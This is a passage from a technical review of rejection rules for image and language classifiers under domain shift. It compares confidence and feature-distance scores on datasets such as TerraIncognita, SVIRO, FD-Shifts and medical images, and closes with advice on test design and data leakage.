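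To see what such a gain costs, suppose a classifier gets 450 of 1,000 images right at location 46, and apply the median figures to it:

| | Deep-KNN | Maximum softmax probability | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images answered | 140 | 780 | 140 |
| Right answers given | 122 | 382 | 81 |
| Wrong answers avoided | 532 | 152 | 491 |
| Right answers lost | 328 | 68 | 369 |

Deep-KNN avoids nearly all the errors but loses almost three quarters of the right answers. The Gaussian mixture loses even more right answers and avoids fewer errors, so Deep-KNN is better whatever the relative weight given to errors and lost right answers.

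Deep-KNN produced the best result in the collection at location 100. It raised accuracy by 34 points, to slightly above its familiar level, but only 31% of the images received answers.

### Large shifts that the scores miss

When LabelMe was the new domain, Deep-KNN, ViM and the Gaussian mixture all had an OOD-Gain of 0, an ID-Gain of −27 and a coverage of 98%. The threshold accepts 95% of familiar images, so these scores rejected a smaller share of LabelMe images (2%) than of images from the training sources (5%). Because the shift gap was 27 points, recovering familiar accuracy would have required rejecting at least 27% of the LabelMe images. A team that measured only coverage would have wrongly concluded that the model worked well on LabelMe.

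DomainNet's quick drawings, which are simple line sketches, had an even larger shift gap of about 51 points. The limit on coverage is therefore 49%, but Deep-KNN accepted 78% of the drawings, with an OOD-Gain of 3 points, and maximum softmax probability accepted 94%, with an OOD-Gain of 0. Deep-KNN's results on infographics were similar, with an OOD-Gain of 3 points, an ID-Gain of −40 and a coverage of 81%.

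These small gains do not prove that Deep-KNN ranks the drawings badly, because if a classifier gets 15% of them right, even a perfect score could raise accuracy by only about 4 points at 78% coverage. A much stricter threshold might have helped on the drawings, but on LabelMe no threshold restored accuracy to its level on familiar data.

*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) describes one possible cause, which is that the features of a network trained on a single domain no longer contain the information that distinguishes a new domain. Such a network can classify its training images without representing what kind of image they are, so an image of another kind may get familiar-looking features. This also happened with closely related domains. The paper proposes a filter that measures distance in the features of DINOv2, a network trained on much more varied images. In one test with a nearby domain,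 preserving the domain information reduced the share of outliers accepted at a 95% threshold to 0.4%. The filter did poorly on some varied datasets because a few extreme familiar images made its threshold very loose.

Müller and colleagues trained on several domains at once, so the explanation may not apply to LabelMe or the quick drawings. Training on several domains could make the problem worse, since a network can classify images from every photo collection without using the differences between them. A filter of this kind could flag LabelMe images as coming from a different source, but it would raise accuracy on the accepted images only if it also ranked easy images ahead of hard ones.

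A shift can also move images into regions the training data already covers. Rabanser and Papernot sheared, rotated and shifted a dataset of points arranged in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. Accuracy fell further below the perfect-ordering bound as these changes grew. After a large enough rotation, some points from one crescent lie where the training data had the other. Their nearest training examples are then close but belong to the wrong class, so a distance score accepts these points and the classifier mislabels them.

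### Many rejections for few errors

On SVIRO, the feature-based scores rejected most of the images from every new car except one, including cars on which the classifiers made hardly any mistakes. Results for six of the ten cars show the contrast:

| New car | Deep-KNN: OOD-Gain, coverage | Maximum softmax probability: OOD-Gain, coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tiguan | +1, 43% | +1, 68% |
| Tucson | +2, 37% | +2, 63% |
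| Hilux | +3, 25% | +2, 69% |
| i3 | +17, 15% | +7, 51% |
| X5 | +20, 16% | +20, 42% |
| Tesla | +21, 5% | +17, 35% |

Deep-KNN's median ID-Gain was zero for all ten cars, and its reported ranges never went above zero. Accuracy on familiar cars must therefore have been close to 100%, because otherwise some classifiers would have exceeded it after rejection. So on the Tucson, a classifier probably started at about 98% accuracy and reached nearly 100%. Deep-KNN rejected 63 of every 100 pictures to avoid about 2 errors, so it lost about 30 correct answers for each error it avoided. Maximum softmax probability lost about 17 for each error.

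If withheld answers are worth nothing, rejection by Deep-KNN is worthwhile on the Tucson only if a wrong answer does about 30 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That could be true of a system that controls an airbag, but ignoring most of the camera's images would cause other problems. The classifiers performed well on the new interior even though its features were far from the training features, so this distance was a poor sign of error.

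The i3, X5 and Tesla also had low coverage, but rejection was more useful because the classifiers made many more errors. On the X5, Deep-KNN lost only about 3 correct answers for each error it avoided. Maximum softmax probability had the same median gain and accepted more than twice as many pictures, but its results varied more between classifiers. On the Tesla, its OOD-Gain ranged from −2 to 27 points and its ID-Gain fell as low as −28, while Deep-KNN's ID-Gain never fell below −1 in the reported range.

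Deep-KNN rejected most of the pictures from both the Tucson and the i3, so a team cannot distinguish the two cars by coverage alone. The team needs labels to tell whether the rejected answers were mostly right.

### Classifiers trained for robustness

Müller and colleagues found that classifiers trained with Fish, GroupDRO and four other methods meant to improve reliability on new domains were not consistently more accurate on accepted images than classifiers trained the ordinary way. Accuracy on accepted images is a fairer comparison than OOD-Gain when the classifiers differ.

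Before rejection, the classifiers also had similar accuracies on both familiar and new data, except for VREx, whose training failed on some DomainNet domains. The differences were also small in other comparisons. In *Invariance Principle Meets Vicinal Risk Minimization*, average accuracy on PACS was 79.8% for ordinary training, 80.7% for GroupDRO and 79.2% for Mixup. *Weighted Risk Invariance* found similar accuracies for all methods on five of the collections, but every method used features from an ordinarily trained network, which may have made the accuracies more alike.

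*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) used ordinary training as its main baseline because it had roughly matched or beaten the alternatives in earlier comparisons. The goal was for the model to correctly identify at least 90% of the images in every class (a recall of 90%). Four robust methods, including VREx, missed this target on most new domains. The paper's own method came closer by naming several possible classes for an image when one is not enough. This gives a person a shorter list to check, instead of withholding the answer.

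A team therefore has little reason to expect that one of these six methods will make its rejection rule more reliable, and ordinary training is a reasonable place to start. The choice of classifier can still matter. At location 46, Deep-KNN's gain ranged from 2 to 54 points among the nine classifiers. A robust method could also help on a particular domain without winning consistently across all 32.

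Accuracy on accepted images also does not measure coverage, so a robust method could still allow a rule to accept more images at the same accuracy. The result does not apply to networks trained for rejection, because all nine scores were added to classifiers that had already been trained.

### Adding unknown classes

The results so far come from closed-world tests. For the open-world test, Müller and colleagues added images of unknown classes to all 16 domains of PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. These images made up as much as 25% of the test data. For PACS, they took classes such as apples, ambulances and bears from DomainNet and tried to match the style, adding clip art to cartoons and sketches to sketches. They added DomainNet pictures of bread, butterflies, cake, carrots and cats to OfficeHome, and PACS photos of elephants, giraffes and horses to TerraIncognita's camera-trap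 images.

Unknown classes change the gains even if the rule treats every known-class image as before. Let *u* be the share of images from unknown classes, *A* the accuracy on known-class images, and *a* the accuracy on accepted known-class images. The classifier is always wrong about unknown classes, so its accuracy before rejection falls to (1 − *u*)*A*. Two simple cases follow:

- **The rule rejects every unknown-class image.** Accuracy on the accepted set stays at *a*. The OOD-Gain is *a* − (1 − *u*)*A*, or (*a* − *A*) + *uA*, so it grows by *uA*.
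- **The rule accepts unknown classes as often as known ones.** They make up a share *u* of the accepted set, so accuracy there is (1 − *u*)*a*. The OOD-Gain is (1 − *u*)(*a* − *A*), so it shrinks by the factor 1 − *u*.

ID-Gain behaves differently. It does not change in the first case and falls by *ua* in the second.

Take Rule F, which accepts 40% of known-class images with 85% accuracy, and suppose 250 of the 1,000 new-site images show species missing from the training list. The rule then accepts 300 known-class images, and 255 of those answers are right. The results depend on how many of the 250 it also accepts:

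| | No unknown species | None of 250 accepted | 64 of 250 accepted | 100 of 250 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no rejection | 60% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Coverage | 40% | 30% | 36.4% | 40% |
| Accuracy on answered images | 85% | 85% | 70.1% | 63.8% |
| OOD-Gain | +25 | +40 | +25 | +18.8 |
| ID-Gain | −5 | −5 | −20 | −26.3 |

With none accepted, OOD-Gain rises by 15 points only because the starting accuracy is lower, and the answers are no better than before. With 64 accepted, OOD-Gain is the same as without unknown species, but accuracy on the answers is 15 points lower. In general, OOD-Gain rises whenever the rule accepts unknown classes at less than (1 − *u*)*A*/(*a* − *uA*) times the rate for known ones, which is about 64% here. A rising OOD-Gain in an open-world test therefore does not show that the answers have stayed reliable. ID-Gain measures reliability more directly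 because its baseline, the accuracy on familiar data, does not depend on *u*.

Müller and colleagues compared the scores using hierarchical regression, which can estimate a trend for each score while allowing for differences between groups of experiments. When unknown classes were present, ViM had an advantage over the other scores, and feature-based scores did best as a group, although output-based scores had been competitive in the closed world.

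They also checked which images each score separates, in test data with 25% unknown classes. An ideal score would treat familiar images and correctly classified new ones alike (an AUROC of 0.5) and perfectly separate familiar images from misclassified new ones (an AUROC of 1). Feature-based scores picked out the misclassified images well but also rejected many correctly classified ones. Output-based scores kept more of the correctly classified images but missed more of the errors. This matches the closed-world results from the camera traps and SVIRO, where filtering with feature-based scores left few predictions, but accurate ones.

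Rejecting too much is less of a problem for unknown classes. ViM and Deep-KNN could filter out images of these classes in all four collections, while each of the other seven scores failed in at least one.

The camera-trap version of this test is probably easier than real use. Its unknown animals appear in ordinary photographs, which differ from camera-trap images in lighting, framing and background as well as species, and a feature-based score could reject them because of any of these differences. A porcupine photographed by the same camera as the coyotes would share their background and lighting, so its features could be much closer to those of known animals.

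Known species can also be hard to tell from unknown ones at a new site. *TrustLoRA* (2025), which proposes a method for detecting failures under several kinds of shift, reports that models struggle to separate known from unknown classes once the known classes have shifted. At camera location 46, Deep-KNN rejected 86% of images, though every animal belonged to a known class. If a new species had also appeared there, the biologist would have had to look for it among hundreds of rejected images of coyotes and bobcats.

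## Evidence from medicine, language and aviation

In the experiments of Müller and colleagues, most of the lead of feature-based scores comes from one collection of camera-trap images. Studies of other data rarely report OOD-Gain, ID-Gain and coverage together, but several publish enough results to calculate some of these measures. In most of these studies, simple output-based scores do at least as well as feature-based ones, and a threshold set on familiar data can let the model answer almost every input in one new dataset and none in another.

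### A benchmark on which softmax did best

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* presents FD-Shifts, a benchmark that compares rejection scores under many kinds of shift. Like Guérin and colleagues, it argues that researchers should judge scores by the errors they catch. It adds that the four research communities studying outliers, errors on familiar data, selective classification and uncertainty estimates all pursue this goal, but with tests that cannot be compared.

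Researchers who study errors on familiar data usually compare methods by AUROC for detecting errors. This comparison is unfair when a method also changes the classifier, because each classifier then makes different errors. A method that damages the classifier can get a better AUROC if the extra errors are easy to detect.

On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet, a second network trained to estimate the probability of the true class, had an AUROC for errors of 0.889. This was higher than the 0.875 of softmax with Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many runs of a network with random parts switched off. But dropout raised the classifier's accuracy from 73.3% to 75.5%, and its AURC was better (0.067 against 0.073). The paper therefore recommends AURC, which counts the classifier's accuracy as well as the ranking. Traub and colleagues later criticised that choice because a few confident errors can dominate the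 average.

FD-Shifts covers corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, camera-trap images from new locations (iWildCam), and cancer images from a new hospital (Camelyon17). BREEDS, another of its datasets, has broad categories of animals and objects, and the shifted images show subtypes missing from training, such as new breeds. Other tests add unknown classes. The table gives results for a Vision Transformer, with maximum softmax probability and Mahalanobis distance as the scores:

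| Shift | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy after the shift | AURC after the shift, softmax | AURC after the shift, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 98.8% | 93.2% | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 91.6% | 77.0% | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| BREEDS, new subtypes | 97.9% | 75.9% | 0.105 | 0.159 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 99.6% | 83.4% | 0.063 | 0.095 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 72.8% | 74.0% | 0.071 | 0.170 |

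Softmax, with or without dropout, was best or close to best on familiar data and on every shift that kept the same classes. Outlier detection scores were best only on unknown classes, mainly those from a very different dataset. For instance, when the network was trained on house numbers and the unknown classes came from CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis distance had an AURC of 0.049 and softmax 0.053.

Rounding can also make softmax look worse than it is. A very confident network gives many images a probability so close to 1 that the computer stores exactly 1, so the score cannot rank those images against each other. For the Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, AUROC for detecting errors was 0.86 with the usual 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit numbers, with the same accuracy. The effect on a 95% threshold should be small, because that threshold lies among the least confident familiar images, far from the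 tied ones.

The benchmark reports accuracy before rejection, so the shift gap can be calculated by subtraction. It does not report the gains or coverage at a fixed threshold. In a small separate test, the researchers used Geifman and El-Yaniv's method to set a threshold for ConfidNet on CIFAR-100, aiming to keep the error rate among accepted images at or below 15%. The error rate stayed within this limit on familiar test images but began to exceed it as image corruption became more intense. They report how far the error rate exceeded the limit, but not the coverage.

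### Why the camera-trap results differ

On TerraIncognita, the camera-trap collection used by Müller and colleagues, Deep-KNN had a far larger OOD-Gain than softmax at the 95% threshold. On iWildCam, softmax ranked errors much better than Mahalanobis distance, with an AUROC of 0.89 against 0.69. Several differences between the studies could explain why softmax did worse than the alternative in one and better in the other.

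The shift in iWildCam is much milder than in TerraIncognita, where the average shift gap was about 41 points. On iWildCam, the Vision Transformer was slightly more accurate at the new cameras than at the old ones, and a convolutional network, an older design, lost only 3 points. A TerraIncognita classifier learns from only three camera locations, while the iWildCam training set has about 130,000 images from more than 200 cameras. With that much variety in training, an unusual background is probably a weaker sign of error.

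The measure also differs. AURC compares scores at equal coverage, whereas part of Deep-KNN's lead at the 95% threshold came from answering fewer images.

Mahalanobis distance may also be a poor representative of feature-based scores, since it was one of the weaker ones in Müller and colleagues' experiments. Liang and colleagues tested a nearest-neighbour score and ViM on iWildCam with a stronger classifier, and both still trailed softmax. They mixed 8,154 familiar images with 42,791 from new locations and averaged the error rate over all coverages up to a limit:

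| Score | Coverage up to 10% | Coverage up to 50% | All coverages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1.4% | 3.6% | 10.1% |
| Nearest neighbour | 8.2% | 5.1% | 10.7% |
| ViM | 7.0% | 6.5% | 12.2% |
| Maximum logit | 25.5% | 24.8% | 27.9% |

Their nearest-neighbour score measures distance between logits instead of features, so it is not quite Deep-KNN. Maximum logit did very badly here but behaved almost like softmax in Müller and colleagues' experiments, so the classifier matters as well as the data. These studies do not separate the explanations. That would require testing the same scores on both collections, at equal coverage and at the 95% threshold. Until someone does that, a team whose training images come from a few cameras should not assume that the iWildCam ranking applies to its own site.

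### Margins and likelihood ratios

Liang and colleagues propose two scores based on margins. The confidence margin, the simpler of the two, is the largest logit minus the second largest. If the logits are 2, 1.5 and 1, the margin is 0.5. Unlike softmax, this score ranks images the same way whatever the scale of the logits. The geometric margin first divides each class's logit by the length of that class's weight vector in the last layer, so it measures a difference between distances to the classes' boundaries.

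One test of the scores used ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 classes, and EVA, a network that classifies 88.8% of the familiar images correctly. The test set combined 50,000 familiar images with 950,000 corrupted copies, so the shifted images dominate the result. AURC was 0.048 for the confidence margin, 0.059 for softmax, 0.068 for nearest neighbours and 0.104 for ViM. At coverages up to 10%, the average error rate was 0.2% for the margin and 4.5% for softmax. On iWildCam, however, the margin was no better than softmax over all coverages and slightly worse at coverages up to 10%.

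Heng and Soh start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem about choosing between two hypotheses. Applied to rejection, it says that among all rules that reject the same share of right answers, the rule that accepts the fewest wrong answers puts a threshold on the ratio

*p*<sub>right</sub>(*x*) / *p*<sub>wrong</sub>(*x*)

The numerator is how common inputs like *x* are among those the classifier gets right, and the denominator is how common they are among those it gets wrong. By Bayes' rule, this ratio rises with the probability that the classifier is right about *x*, so the ideal ranking is the same as in Chow's rule.

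Heng and Soh estimate their ratio by splitting the training images into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. Their Δ-KNN score compares the distances from a new image to its nearest neighbours in each group. In a simplified version with one neighbour, the score is the logarithm of the distance to the nearest wrong example divided by the distance to the nearest right one. An image at distance 2 from a right example and 4 from a wrong one scores log 2, and so does an image at distances 10 and 20, although Deep-KNN would rate the second image five times as unfamiliar. Δ-KNN therefore does not reject an image merely for being far from the training data, which is how feature-based scores rejected so many correct predictions on the car interiors of SVIRO.

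They tested this on ImageNet and six shifted versions of it, including sketches, artistic renditions and corrupted images. One of their classifiers was CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. Its user can change the list of classes at any time, and for this reason Heng and Soh expect most shifts that such models meet to change the look of the images rather than the classes. The average AURC for CLIP was:

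| Score | Average AURC |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.098 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.084 |
| Δ-KNN | 0.059 |
| Confidence margin | 0.057 |
| Δ-KNN and confidence margin combined | 0.050 |

Separating right from wrong training examples removed much of the weakness of nearest-neighbour distance, but the confidence margin did slightly better without any training data. The combined score needs few labels. On ImageNet alone, it matched the margin with only 0.1% of the labelled images. The theorem guarantees the best ranking only if the ratio is correct for the new data, but the estimate comes from familiar images. Its success under shift is therefore an experimental finding that might not hold on another dataset.

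Both studies also test a language model that predicts star ratings from Amazon product reviews, where the shifted reviews come from new users. On a mixture of familiar and shifted reviews, Heng and Soh measured an AURC of 0.139 for softmax, 0.142 for Δ-KNN and 0.213 for plain nearest neighbours. The best combination reached 0.136, so the choice among the better scores made little difference.

Neither study sets a threshold, and both mix familiar with shifted data, so the gains and coverage on the shifted domain cannot be recovered. The shift gap on Amazon can be, with some algebra. Heng and Soh also publish a normalised AURC, which is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one:

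normalised AURC = (AURC − best) / (*e* − best), where best = *e* + (1 − *e*) ln(1 − *e*)

Here *e* is the error rate without rejection. For softmax, the two published figures are 0.122 and 0.368 on familiar reviews, which gives *e* ≈ 26.5%, or an accuracy of about 73.5%. On the mixture they are 0.139 and 0.401, which gives *e* ≈ 28.1%. If about two thirds of the mixture is shifted, as in Liang and colleagues' test set, accuracy on the shifted reviews is about 71%. The gap is only 2 or 3 points, so this is a weak test of rejection under shift.

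### A new hospital

Accuracy gaps can be much larger for medical images. On Camelyon17, the convolutional network in FD-Shifts fell from 94.0% accuracy on familiar hospitals to 73.9% on the new one. Even with a score that ranked the images perfectly, a rule would have to reject at least a fifth of the new images to keep accuracy at the familiar level. The actual ranking also got worse, as Rabanser and Papernot found on the same data. Putting the published AURC and accuracy for softmax into Heng and Soh's formula gives a normalised AURC of roughly 0.14 on the familiar hospitals and 0.47 on the new one.

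Monte Carlo dropout, a popular way to estimate uncertainty, lowered the Vision Transformer's accuracy on the new hospital from 83.4% to 60.5%, though results on Camelyon17 vary a lot between training runs. Accuracy on familiar hospitals was still 99.6% with dropout, so a hospital could not have predicted the loss from that figure.

Sadib and colleagues set thresholds on the 5,000 thyroid ultrasound images used to develop their system, then applied them unchanged to 614 images from another collection. The system suggests whether to do a biopsy, but leaves the decision to a radiologist if its five networks disagree too much or the probability of cancer is intermediate. The two collections differed in how the images were cropped and in the share of nodules that were malignant.

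Their published counts are enough to calculate all three quantities. An answer is right if it suggests a biopsy for a malignant nodule or no biopsy for a benign one. The two policies below differ in how many familiar images should pass the disagreement test, and coverage is the share that received a suggestion in the end:

| | Familiar images, 80% policy | New images, 80% policy | New images, 50% policy |
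|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no rejection | 88.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Coverage | 69% | 37% | 16% |
| Accuracy on answered images | 95.3% | 63.4% | 78.0% |
| Gain from rejection | +6.5 | −3.4 | +11.2 |
| ID-Gain | not applicable | −25.4 | −10.8 |

On familiar images, rejection cut the error rate among the answers by more than half. On the new images, accuracy fell by 3.4 points under the 80% policy. With only 227 answers, that drop could be chance, but there is no sign of a gain. The stricter policy did raise accuracy, but it answered only one image in six.

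Overall accuracy fell because the policy rejected nearly all of the benign predictions, which were the more reliable kind. Without rejection, the system would have called 356 of the new images malignant, with 54.5% accuracy, and 258 benign, with 83.7% accuracy. The 80% policy kept 221 of the malignant predictions and raised accuracy among them to 62.4%, but it kept only 6 of the benign ones. A hospital would miss this difference if it looked only at overall accuracy, and would think that rejection had worked if it looked only at biopsy suggestions.

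*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) studied a Google system that screened photographs of the retina at clinics in Thailand. During the first six months, the system refused 21% of 1,838 images because their quality was too low, which makes coverage 79%. Nurses often had to take the photographs in rooms that were not dark enough. A refusal could send a patient to a specialist at another site, even when the nurse saw nothing wrong. The study examined how people used the system, so it doesn't report the accuracies needed to calculate either gain.

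### Language models that can decline to answer

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD and tested it on mixtures of SQuAD and other question sets. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions, so they trained a second model, a calibrator, to predict its errors, using SQuAD questions and some from another source that was not in the test. At 80% accuracy, the model could answer 56% of the questions when the calibrator was used to reject the rest, compared with 48% when its own softmax probabilities were used. These percentages are for the whole mixture, so they don't show how many of the unfamiliar questions the model answered.

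The more recent *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea and reports more of what is needed. It tested language models that choose from a list of options, such as the topic of a news story or the purpose of a customer's message. The models were Qwen3 versions with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, both fine-tuned on four familiar tasks. The rejection score comes from a small model that predicts errors using the spread of the probabilities, the largest probability, the gap between the top two, and the number of options. This small model was trained on the familiar tasks and on two outside tasks that were not in the test.

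They used the same sources to set the threshold, with separate examples, so that at most 10% of accepted answers would be wrong, with 90% confidence. The table combines their accuracies, which are averages over three training runs, with coverage and error rates from one run, so the gains are approximate. Accuracy on familiar tasks was 78.5% for the small model and 91.4% for the larger one. Where the model answered something, the cells show OOD-Gain, ID-Gain and coverage:

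| New data | Small model: accuracy before rejection | Small model: result | Larger model: accuracy before rejection | Larger model: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers' messages, 77 options | 19.2% | nothing answered | 56.3% | nothing answered |
| Financial news on Twitter, 20 options | 38.2% | nothing answered | 59.5% | nothing answered |
| MMLU | 46.5% | +26, −6, 18% | 71.3% | +13, −7, 67% |
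| Requests, half of which fit no listed purpose | 71.5% | +21, +14, 14% | 86.2% | nothing answered |
| News topics in very unequal numbers | 89.0% | +4, +14, 89% | 87.4% | +4, 0, 94% |
| Familiar tasks with a near-duplicate option added | 69.3% | +24, +15, 53% | 89.1% | +7, +5, 80% |

Thresholds chosen in the same way gave coverage anywhere from 0% to 94%, a range as wide as the one across image domains. On MMLU, the small model gained 26 points, but 27% of its accepted answers were still wrong, far above the 10% limit. Refusing to answer on all the bank messages was reasonable, because even the most confident 5% of the small model's choices on bank messages and financial news were wrong 30% to 60% of the time. The failed attempt to certify a rule for moving from SQuAD to NewsQA also left every question unanswered.

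Saeed and colleagues then replaced their learned score with the maximum probability and set its threshold by the same procedure. Over nine new datasets and three training runs, the small model exceeded the error limit in 15 of 27 tests with the maximum probability and in 5 with the learned score. The learned score reduced average coverage only from 43.4% to 37.9%. The two scores ranked answers about equally well within each dataset, so an evaluation based only on AURC would have found almost no difference (0.229 and 0.228). The learned score mainly made one threshold work better across datasets. Saeed and colleagues suggest that this is because the datasets have different numbers of options, and a given probability can mean something different with 77 options than with two.

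The advantage depended on the model. With the larger model, using the maximum probability exceeded the limit in 5 tests, and using the learned score exceeded it in 3. Without fine-tuning, the larger model answered 52.6% of the shifted inputs using the maximum probability and stayed within the limit on every dataset. The full system, which adds further signals to the learned score, accepted no inputs at that limit.

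Saeed and colleagues measured how far each input's features were from those of familiar inputs. This feature distance was a poor predictor of errors, with an AUROC of only 0.54 for the small model and 0.50 for the larger one. Some unfamiliar requests were easy, and the models gave confident wrong answers to some knowledge questions that looked familiar. The same distance worked very well for detecting a change in the source of the inputs. When simulated streams switched entirely to a new domain, a detector based on it raised an alarm in at least 97% of cases, after about a dozen inputs.

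They also removed the correct option from some familiar questions, leaving only wrong answers. The small model declined 36% of these questions. The larger model declined only 17%, although it was more accurate on ordinary questions.

### Runway detection

In aviation, an aircraft may have to act on an answer before a person can review it. Dario and colleagues (2026) tested a stack of monitors on a system that detects runways in camera images. The monitors rejected about half of the error sources but reduced availability by about 0.3.

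Whether this makes the accepted answers more accurate depends on the detector's accuracy before rejection. Suppose that half of the error sources means half of the wrong answers, and that availability cost is the share of all images on which the system loses a right answer, as in the simple case of Guerin and colleagues' measures:

| Accuracy before rejection | Wrong answers avoided | Right answers lost | Coverage | Accuracy on answered images | OOD-Gain |
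|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 30% | 65% | 92.3% | +2.3 |
| 70% | 15% | 30% | 55% | 72.7% | +2.7 |
| 50% | 25% | 30% | 45% | 44.4% | −5.6 |

Under these assumptions, rejection raises accuracy only if the detector starts above 60%. Even at 90%, the system rejects six right answers for each wrong one. That may be acceptable if the pilot can land by sight, but not if the aircraft has no other way to find the runway. Image corruption, such as blur or noise, can lower the detector's accuracy and change what the monitors reject, so the two figures measured on clean images may not hold in bad weather.

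## Designing and reporting a sound test

A team can measure both gains and coverage in one test, provided that it keeps separate data for each step.

### The order of the steps

1. Split the familiar data into training, validation and test sets, and put the new domain aside.
2. Train the classifier on the training set and fit the rejection score to the same images. For Deep-KNN, fitting means storing their features.
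3. Score the validation images and set the threshold, usually the 95% threshold.
4. On the familiar test images, measure the classifier's accuracy without rejection and the share of images that the rule accepts (ID coverage).
5. Run the classifier and the rule on the new domain without changing either. Measure accuracy before rejection, accuracy on the accepted images, and coverage, then subtract to get the two gains.

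Using the same images for two of these roles causes a predictable error:

| Roles merged | Error |
|---|---|
| Training and validation | The threshold is too strict, because training images look more familiar than any new image |
| Training and familiar test | Familiar accuracy is too high, so ID-Gain looks worse than it is |
| Validation and familiar test | ID coverage is 95% by construction, so it cannot reveal a bad threshold |
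| Training and new domain | The domain is no longer new, so accuracy and coverage there are too high |
| Validation and new domain | The threshold suits the new domain better than one that a team could set in advance |
| Familiar test and new domain | Familiar accuracy includes shifted images and is usually too low, so ID-Gain looks better than it is |

A rejection threshold set on the training images can be far too strict. In Deep-KNN with *k* set to 1, every training image is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, so a threshold set on those distances is also zero. The rule then rejects every new image that is not an exact copy of a training image.

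Müller and colleagues kept these four datasets separate but used the validation set both to choose the best version of each network and to set the threshold. The chosen version may do slightly better on those images than on others, which would make the threshold a little too strict.

Training and test sets can share identical images saved as separate files. Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026), in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, checked a public collection of 5,318 eye photographs for exact copies. They found 942 photographs in groups of identical images with more than one diagnosis, and 167 of these groups were labelled both glaucoma and healthy. An image in both the training and test sets can raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether its labels agree, and Deep-KNN gives it a distance of zero. Sourav, Miti and Mony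 removed the copies, but the collection has no patient identifiers, so different photographs of the same patient may still be in both sets.

It is also hard to avoid looking at results from the new domain while designing a system. Sourav and colleagues tested their system on several outside collections, but they acknowledge that two of these are not independent tests because they had seen results on them during design. For a third, REFUGE, they wrote down the hypothesis, the measure and the criterion for success before computing any predictions, and recorded a digital fingerprint of the file so that later changes would show. A team testing a rejection rule can do the same with its score and threshold.

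### Leakage through pretraining and model selection

Even if a team keeps the new domain out of its own training data, its network may already have learned from similar images. Most image classifiers start from a network that someone else has pretrained, meaning already trained on a large collection such as ImageNet. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined how much of the accuracy on new domains comes from this pretraining in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*.

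They compared two ways of adapting such a network. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole network to the training domains. Linear probing adjusts only the last layer, so the classifier relies mostly on what the network learned from ImageNet. Accuracy on the new domain was:

| New domain | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| PACS photos | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| OfficeHome, average | 67.9% | 65.5% |
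| TerraIncognita, average | 37.6% | 48.1% |

On photos and on OfficeHome, learning more from the training domains did not help. Linear probing generally outperformed other methods on domains that resembled ImageNet. With a network pretrained on images without labels, linear probing lost its lead, and on OfficeHome it reached only 43.4%, against 57.3% for fine-tuning. The paper concludes that ImageNet's images and labels leak information about the test domains. But fine-tuning can also damage good pretrained features, as the paper acknowledges, so the comparison is stronger evidence of reliance on pretraining than of leakage.

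In a rejection test, this kind of leakage raises accuracy on the new domain before any images are rejected, so a rejection rule has less room to improve it. Leakage matters less if the team will use the same pretrained network on images that are as similar to ImageNet as the test images are. But a test on ordinary photographs could overstate how well the classifier would do on infrared pictures taken at night.

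The second leak comes from choosing a model by its results on the new domain. Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained networks with many settings and found that choosing the best setting on the test domain, rather than on familiar validation data, raised average accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 points. When they chose a single setting for three test domains together, this advantage shrank by 35% to 79%.

They therefore recommend either pretraining without labels or not pretraining at all, and testing each trained model on several domains. With both changes, the ranking of ten training methods shifted considerably. RSC rose from seventh to second, and Fishr fell from third to eighth with one network design and to sixth with another. SWAD stayed first throughout.

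Rejection adds choices, including the score, its settings and the percentile for the threshold. Suppose a team tries nine scores, each accepting 400 new images with a true accuracy of 85%, and reports the best result. If the nine results varied independently, the winner would look 2 to 3 points better than it is, on average. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 textbook, argues that repeated testing on a "new" domain is contradictory, because every test uses that domain. Researchers still need benchmarks to track progress, but a benchmark that a field has used for years no longer tests methods on a new domain.

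Later work largely supports the concern about pretraining but differs on the remedy. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) compared versions of CLIP trained on equal numbers of images. A version trained only on natural photographs was much worse at recognising drawings and other renditions than one trained on an ordinary sample of web images. So CLIP's apparent ability to handle new styles came largely from having those styles in its training data.

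Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, found that having similar images in the pretraining data predicted accuracy only weakly. A better predictor was how closely the pretrained network already matched an image to its correct label. They kept the strong pretraining used in practice and split the test images by this match. The best single method got 84.7% of the well-matched images right and 57.1% of the poorly matched ones.

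Part of that 28-point drop occurs because the poorly matched images are harder, not because the network fails to generalise. Even a network that was also trained on the test domain fell from 91.0% to 75.8%. The split is still useful for checking whether a rejection rule works on images that pretraining did not already solve. It cannot serve as a rejection score, because it requires the correct label.

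*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that models like CLIP have probably already seen most existing domains, so they should be tested on more diverse and challenging new data. Newer data alone may not be enough. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) tested forecasting models on data from after their training. One model family had the largest advantage, in the domain that made up most of the pretraining data for one of its models. A camera-trap team should likewise hold out whole sites, not just later months from the training sites.

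### How precise the results are

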